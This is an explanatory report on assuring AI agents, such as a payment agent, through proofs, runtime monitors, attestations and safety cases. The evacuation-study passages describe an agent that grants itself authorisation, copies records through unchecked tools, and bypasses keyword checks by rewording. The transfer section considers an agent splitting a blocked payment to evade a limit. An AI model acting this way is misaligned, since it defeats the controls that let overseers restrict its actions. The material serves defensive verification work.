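When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their proposal, one obvious objection was that a large proof could take specialists years. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats this labour as the bottleneck the proposal had identified. Its pipeline for agent harnesses shows on a small scale that language models can now do much of the work, and Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show this on a larger scale.

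Language models can also build the verifiers. Webbe and Bak used Claude Code to write a neural network verifier, vibecheck, in two months. It placed second of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, ahead of several that university teams had developed over years.

A machine-written verifier needs more caution than a machine-written proof, which Lean can check step by step. Most network verifiers just report that a property holds. The competition accepts that answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so it includes problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden violations. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so an input very close to the boundary may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. To decide such cases, the organisers had to fix the software version for 2026 and set a tolerance of 0.0001 on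 outputs.

Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps with harnesses, policy engines and other ordinary code, where the obstacle was mainly the expert time required. It helps less with large networks. Better tools will verify bigger networks, but the number of cases can still grow too large to check, and someone still has to define harmful text. A pipeline can finish every proof without anyone having stated the right requirement, as shown by the document agent in Moon and Varshney's experiment, whose safety rule turned out to restrict nothing.

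The same holds for world models. A language model could draft a detailed model of how suppliers, managers and fraudsters behave, and prove within an hour that the payment agent loses almost nothing to fraud in that modelled world. The company would still have to measure how often its real managers approve forged invoices, perhaps by sending them some as a test.

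## Combining proofs, monitors and scenario results before deployment

The payment company can prove that its harness refuses unapproved transfers, but it can only test whether the agent deals honestly with suppliers. It has to combine the two kinds of evidence before deployment, and a finished proof changes which tests are worth running.

### Testing what a proof assumes

Suppose a proof shows that a property P holds whenever a set of assumptions A holds. A breach of P can then happen only if A is false, so

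chance of a breach of P ≤ chance that A fails

If A contains several assumptions, the right-hand side is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, even if the failures are related. The proof of the payment rule relies mainly on four assumptions: every transfer passes through the harness, the harness reads the payee and amount correctly from the model's text, the approval log contains only real decisions by managers, and the formula matches what the company means by its rule.

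Once the company has the proof, it learns little from another thousand scenarios in which the agent uses the normal transfer tool without approval, because the harness will block the transfer each time. It would learn more by looking for a second route to the bank or by having the agent try to write to the approval log. It could also send an order for "14.000" dollars, which many Europeans would read as fourteen thousand but a badly written parser would read as fourteen. The remaining tests can cover actions outside the proof, such as emails to suppliers.

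Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found two failed assumptions in their own monitor. The monitor checks a simulated agent that plans military medical evacuations, and one of its rules keeps patients' records off unauthorised networks. Three of the five tools that could put a record on a network skipped this check, so the agent could copy a record straight to an unauthorised network. The team found these gaps through an audit, a test that changed the order of steps, and a live agent that used the same order on its own. They then wrote a test to confirm that each of the five tools is refused when it tries to put a record on an unauthorised network.

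The other failure concerned permissions and, as in the first, the rule itself was correct. The agent needed an authorisation to release a record, but it also had access to the tool that grants authorisations, so it granted one to itself. The monitor now records who granted each authorisation and ignores any that came from the agent.

The 3/n bound limits how often something happens in random trials. It does not apply to searches of this kind, because a second route to the bank either exists or doesn't. If testers fail to find one in 300 attempts, the company can be more confident that there is none, but no formula turns those attempts into a probability. The "chance that A fails" is therefore a degree of belief, and combining it with a measured failure rate takes care.

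### A tested model and a possibly perfect monitor

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, and its target was at most one failure per thousand demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to combine the evidence about two such systems.

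Multiplying two systems' ordinary failure rates is a mistake because both systems tend to fail on the same hard demands. Littlewood and Rushby avoided this by using the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, instead of its failure rate.

For the payment agent, let p_A be the chance that the model orders an unapproved large transfer while handling an invoice, and let p_B be the probability that the monitor is imperfect. An unapproved payment goes out only if the model orders it and the monitor lets it through. A perfect monitor never does that. Assume the worst about an imperfect one, that it lets every such order through. Then

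chance of an unapproved payment ≤ P(model orders it and monitor is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Multiplying the two numbers is valid because whether the monitor has a flaw does not depend on which invoice arrives. If p_A and p_B are known, seeing the model misbehave on one invoice does not change the probability that the monitor has a flaw.

No failures in 1,800 scenarios gives an upper bound of 0.17% for p_A. If the company puts p_B at 5%, the product is at most 0.0085%, or about one unapproved payment in 12,000.

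That figure averages two different cases. There is a 95% probability that the monitor is perfect and no unapproved payment ever goes out, and a 5% probability that it has a flaw, in which case the rate could be as high as 0.17%. At a thousand large transfers a day, the average works out at 31 unapproved payments a year, but the chance that the company ever makes one is at most 5%. A company that cannot tolerate any unapproved payments should give more weight to the 5% chance of a flaw than to the average.

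The 0.17% is only a 95% confidence bound. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, extended the method to cases where assessors are unsure of both numbers. Littlewood and Rushby sum up the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the company is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.17% and 90% confident that p_B is below 5%, it can be 85% confident that the combined rate is below 0.0085%.

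The 5% figure is harder to justify. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 1% and 0.01% credible for thoroughly verified software, but admitted that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities. The evidence from agents is less encouraging. One of the four specifications in Moon and Varshney's experiment restricted nothing, and Kekatos and colleagues discovered the ways around their monitor only after finishing the rest of their evaluation. The claim is also fragile, because Littlewood and Rushby require the simple system to be completely replaced if the final tests reveal a single fault in it.

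### Shared mistakes, attackers and wrong rules

An assessor who sees the model misread the word "approval" in tests may begin to wonder whether the monitor's author misread it too. Doubts about the two parts are then no longer independent. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared causes into one term, C, and assume that if a shared fault exists, the system always fails:

chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

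In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. The result is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim less than 1 in 100,000 for shared faults, however good the evidence looks.

C could easily be the largest term in the bound for the payment agent. If there is a 1% chance that the scenarios and the monitor are both based on the same misreading of the handbook, the bound rises from 0.0085% to just over 1%. Having a manager review a dozen example traces would then reduce the risk more than another proof would.

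The company measured p_A on its own test invoices, but an attacker who finds wording that fools the model every time raises p_A to 100% for the invoices they send. Only the 5% factor then reduces the risk, and the attacker can search for the monitor's flaw as well.

A wrong rule can do harm even when the monitor applies it correctly. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor on the Airbus A300 had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby use this case to argue that how well a rule matches the event it stands for varies between situations, so engineers have to measure it as a rate. In the payment company, an entry in the approval log stands for a manager's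 informed agreement, but it will sometimes be a poor substitute for that agreement.

The Flight 903 monitor did its damage through a false alarm, and false alarms need their own place in the calculation. For a main system with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby bound the risk per unit of time by

c₁ × ( M₁ + F_A × P_B1 ) + c₂ × ( M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2 )

Here c₁ is the cost of a missed breach and c₂ the cost of a false alarm. F_A is the main system's failure rate. P_B1 and P_B2 are the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect at catching breaches and at avoiding false alarms, and F_B2 is its false-alarm rate if it is imperfect at avoiding them. M₁ and M₂ cover failures in parts that the main system and the monitor share, such as a common sensor. A false alarm from the payment monitor takes a manager a few minutes to handle, so the company can accept a much larger P_B2 than an aircraft maker can.

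### Monitors as judges in a simulation

The original Trust Certificate uses a language model to decide whether an agent passed a simulated test, but the model can miss failures. A formal monitor always gives the same verdict on the same trace and can identify the rule the agent broke.

The evacuation study shows how this works. The simulator holds a map, a set of computer networks, the casualty records and the permissions that commanders have granted. The agent chooses landing zones, requests clearances and sends records to hospitals. Software outside the agent turns each tool call into a timestamped event and applies it to a copy of the simulated world. If the result would break a rule, the software discards the copy and refuses the call. The rules are of three kinds:

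| What the rule concerns | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | A casualty's record must not be able to reach an unauthorised network |
| Time | An aircraft needs a recent clearance to launch, and an urgent casualty must leave within an hour of the report |
| Meaning of text | A "sanitised" summary that still identifies the patient counts as a patient record |

Some violations combine actions that can each be lawful alone. For example, an aircraft misuses the medical emblem if it carries the protective medical marking, crosses the front line, and has a cargo list whose free-text part mentions ammunition. The monitor refuses the crossing, the step that completes the violation.

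The team wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 | Harmless runs blocked, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Any one kind of rule | 7 | 0 |
| The best pair | 3 | 0 |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 1 | 0 |
| All three, also blocking suspected violations | 0 | 0 |
| Each call judged without its history | 6 | 3 |

Nine attacks that a team designs against its own rules are weak evidence, and zero successes in nine is consistent with a success rate of up to 30%. Kekatos and colleagues also generated 400 random variations, changing distances, deadlines, permissions and the order of steps. The monitor missed no attack and blocked no harmless run, which puts both error rates below about 2% for scenarios of these types. However, all 400 were variations on seven families that the team had designed. The monitor also checks text only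 against a fixed list of keywords, so an attacker could get past it by rewording.

The random scenarios revealed a mistake in the monitor that the hand-written ones had missed. The monitor looked up some permissions under the wrong identifier, so it refused all 33 harmless runs in which a commander had properly authorised a new data link. The hand-written attack of this type included no authorisation, so the monitor correctly refused it despite the faulty lookup. The error rates above come from the corrected monitor.

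Using the same monitor to guard the agent and to grade it creates a shared fault of the kind that C represents. When the evacuation agent copied a record to a forbidden network through an unchecked tool, no rule fired, and a judge that relied on the monitor would have recorded a pass. The test therefore needs a separate check of the outcome. For the payment agent, the test software could compare the simulated bank's ledger with a list of the simulated managers' actual decisions.

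### Testing the agent with its monitor switched on

If the harness refuses a transfer of 14,000 dollars, the agent might respond with two transfers of 7,000, which the rule as written allows. The split payment would never appear in tests without the monitor, because the original transfer would have gone through.

The evacuation team measured the effect of refusals with a simple scripted planner that had to deliver a casualty's record quickly and had no information about the release rules. In 400 runs without the monitor, the planner delivered every record but broke a rule 77% of the time. With the monitor on, it broke no rules and delivered 85% of the records. The monitor refused an action in 308 runs, and the planner still delivered the record in 248 of them. In the other 60, no permitted hospital was within reach, so it was correct not to deliver the record.

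The 80.5% recovery rate came from a planner that the team had programmed to respond sensibly to each kind of refusal, so it is not evidence about language models. A smaller experiment used a real model, Llama 3.2 3B. When its input contained an attacker's instruction, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. The monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls in runs without an attack and 2.4 in runs with one, so most of the disruption was to harmless work. Sah and colleagues also found that small models often failed to finish their tasks after a refusal.

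The company can estimate p_A from the tests it runs with the monitor on, without a second set with the monitor off. Until the first refusal, the agent behaves as it would without a monitor, as long as nothing in its prompt mentions one. Every run in which the agent orders an unapproved transfer therefore counts towards p_A, whether the monitor stopped the transfer or the ledger shows that it went through. The rest of the run shows whether the agent recovers.

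### An attestation for the payment agent

The company can now replace the single pass rate of the original certificate with separate entries. With invented figures, the document might contain the following:

| Field | Entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Versions | Hashes of the harness, monitor, prompt and tools; the provider's version name for the rented model |
| Envelope | Read supplier invoices, request approvals, order transfers; autonomy level L2 |
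| Proved property | Every transfer above 10,000 dollars uses up one approval for the same payee and amount, in runs of any length |
| Assumptions, each with its latest test | No other route to the bank; correct reading of payees and amounts; only managers can create approvals; the verifier and compiler are correct |
| Bounded check | No double payment within 30 steps, in a model with two simultaneous orders |
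| Monitor rules | The approval rule, plus an alert for any payee not in past records |
| Scenario results, monitor on | Unapproved transfers ordered: 0 of 1,800 (at most 0.17%, or 0.32% allowing for similar scenarios). Invoices handled correctly: 1,620 of 1,800 (88.5% to 91.3%) |
| Risks not covered | Forged invoices that a manager approves; misleading emails; large payments split into small ones |
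| Expiry | A change to any listed version, a new tool, a failed assumption, or six months |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The bounded check needs a stated model size as well as a number of steps, because checking a model with only two orders would miss a fault that requires three simultaneous orders.

Separate entries make it easier to see what a change affects. If the provider updates the language model, the scenario results no longer apply, but the proof still does because it holds for any sequence of tool calls. With the new model in place, the company should still repeat its searches for a second route to the bank. A higher autonomy level would also call for more testing. Tuan and Sanyal require more scenarios and a higher pass mark at each step up their autonomy scale.

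An assumption can fail without any listed version changing, for example when the bank opens a new way to order payments. The company could detect such a failure by comparing each day's bank statement with the approval log. Any large payment without an approval would show that one of the assumptions had failed, even if every check inside the harness had passed.

Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring this sort of outcome, citing an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but the fuel computer in charge could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate system could detect low fuel in the tanks that feed the engines, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among all the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier in the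 flight.

### Hardware-backed test records

An outsider who reads the attestation still has to trust that the company ran the stated tests on the stated model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, remove most of that trust with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The procedure has four steps:

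1. The environment starts a known piece of software, and the chip signs a hash of it with a key that cannot leave the hardware.
2. The developer and the auditor check that signature. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test code and data, so neither sees the other's material.
3. The environment runs the tests and signs a record that links the hashes of the model, code and data to the result. It publishes the record in a public log.
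4. When a customer later uses the model, the environment checks that its hash matches the log and signs each reply.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At that speed, 1,800 agent scenarios of 10,000 tokens each would take one machine almost four months. The cost given in the paper's introduction is 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for a CPU without the protection. Based on the prices in the paper's results, the protected run cost about 48 times as much as a GPU run. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs that have the same protection. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a later paper with a similar name, describes how to use such GPUs to certify a secret model's score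 on a benchmark of resistance to planted instructions.

Both schemes require trust in the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken protections of this kind before. The signed score also applies only to the compressed model, which answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

An authentic test record can still contain a wrong verdict, so the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats the correctness of a test's judge and the authenticity of its record as separate problems. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adds that verifying the hardware does not establish which tools an agent may use or which data it may see, so the signed record should also include the agent's permissions.

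A public log could also discourage a company from repeating a test until the agent passes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an agency publish the hashes of its approved model, prompt and scoring rules in advance, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results. If the payment company had to do this and log every run, outsiders could count the failed attempts, though they would not see any tests it ran privately on other machines.

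### When several agents work together

Suppose one agent reads invoices, another matches them to orders and a third pays. Write pᵢ for the chance that agent i breaches its own rule on a given invoice. Then

chance that at least one agent breaches its rule ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds however the failures are related. Three agents with a bound of 0.17% each have a combined bound of 0.51%, and ten have 1.7%. The chances that each bound is wrong also add up, so if each comes with 95% confidence, the company can be only 85% confident that all three hold.

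The numbers have to come from tests of the whole chain of agents. An agent that pays correctly when it receives real invoices may do worse when it receives another agent's summaries, where a forged approval can look like an established fact.

Proofs about different agents can be combined only if no agent breaks another's assumptions. Suppose the company adds an agent to tidy up old entries in the approval log. Both its attestation and the payment agent's may be accurate, but the payment proof assumes that only managers can create approvals, which is false if the new agent can edit the log. The company can look for such conflicts by using a solver to check whether any agent's permissions allow it to write to the log.

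Hardware can help agents identify one another. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that treats every agent, model and tool as untrusted until the hardware has measured it. With such a system, the payment agent's harness could reject messages from an unlisted version of the invoice reader. It would still accept a false message from a listed version, such as a message based on a forged invoice.

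### Safety cases and audits

Engineers in dangerous industries present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They identify the losses to avoid and claim that each will happen no more often than is tolerable. They then divide these claims into smaller ones and support each with evidence. The payment company's main claim might be that wrongful payments will cost it less than 50,000 dollars a year. The attestation supports the part of this claim about large unapproved transfers. The company would need other evidence about forged invoices that managers approve and payments too small to need approval.

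According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines allow a system to reach Level A, the strictest level of assurance, with a main component built only to Level C if the monitor meets Level A. A language model would not meet even Level C, since nobody can explain in detail how it works, but developers could still hold the monitor to a stricter standard than the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want regulators to encourage safety cases for whole deployed systems and to require external monitors in high-risk uses. They consider it intractable to make an opaque model trustworthy from the inside, and would treat it as an untrusted part that other software has to check. This works well for the payment limit. But they concede that for many general-purpose agents it is hard even to specify a correct result, and that the checker will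 often have to use AI itself. The two-channel argument can't be used in that case, because nobody could credibly claim that such a checker is perfect.

Some laws already apply to the deployed system. Tuan and Sanyal note that the European Union's AI Act requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, and that Vietnam's AI law puts banking and insurance in that category, with compliance due by September 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, instead requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Hardware-backed records could let those auditors confirm a developer's test results without obtaining the model. But an audit of the developer cannot cover the harness, permissions and approval process that a customer builds around the model, so the payment company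 would have to arrange its own audit of those.
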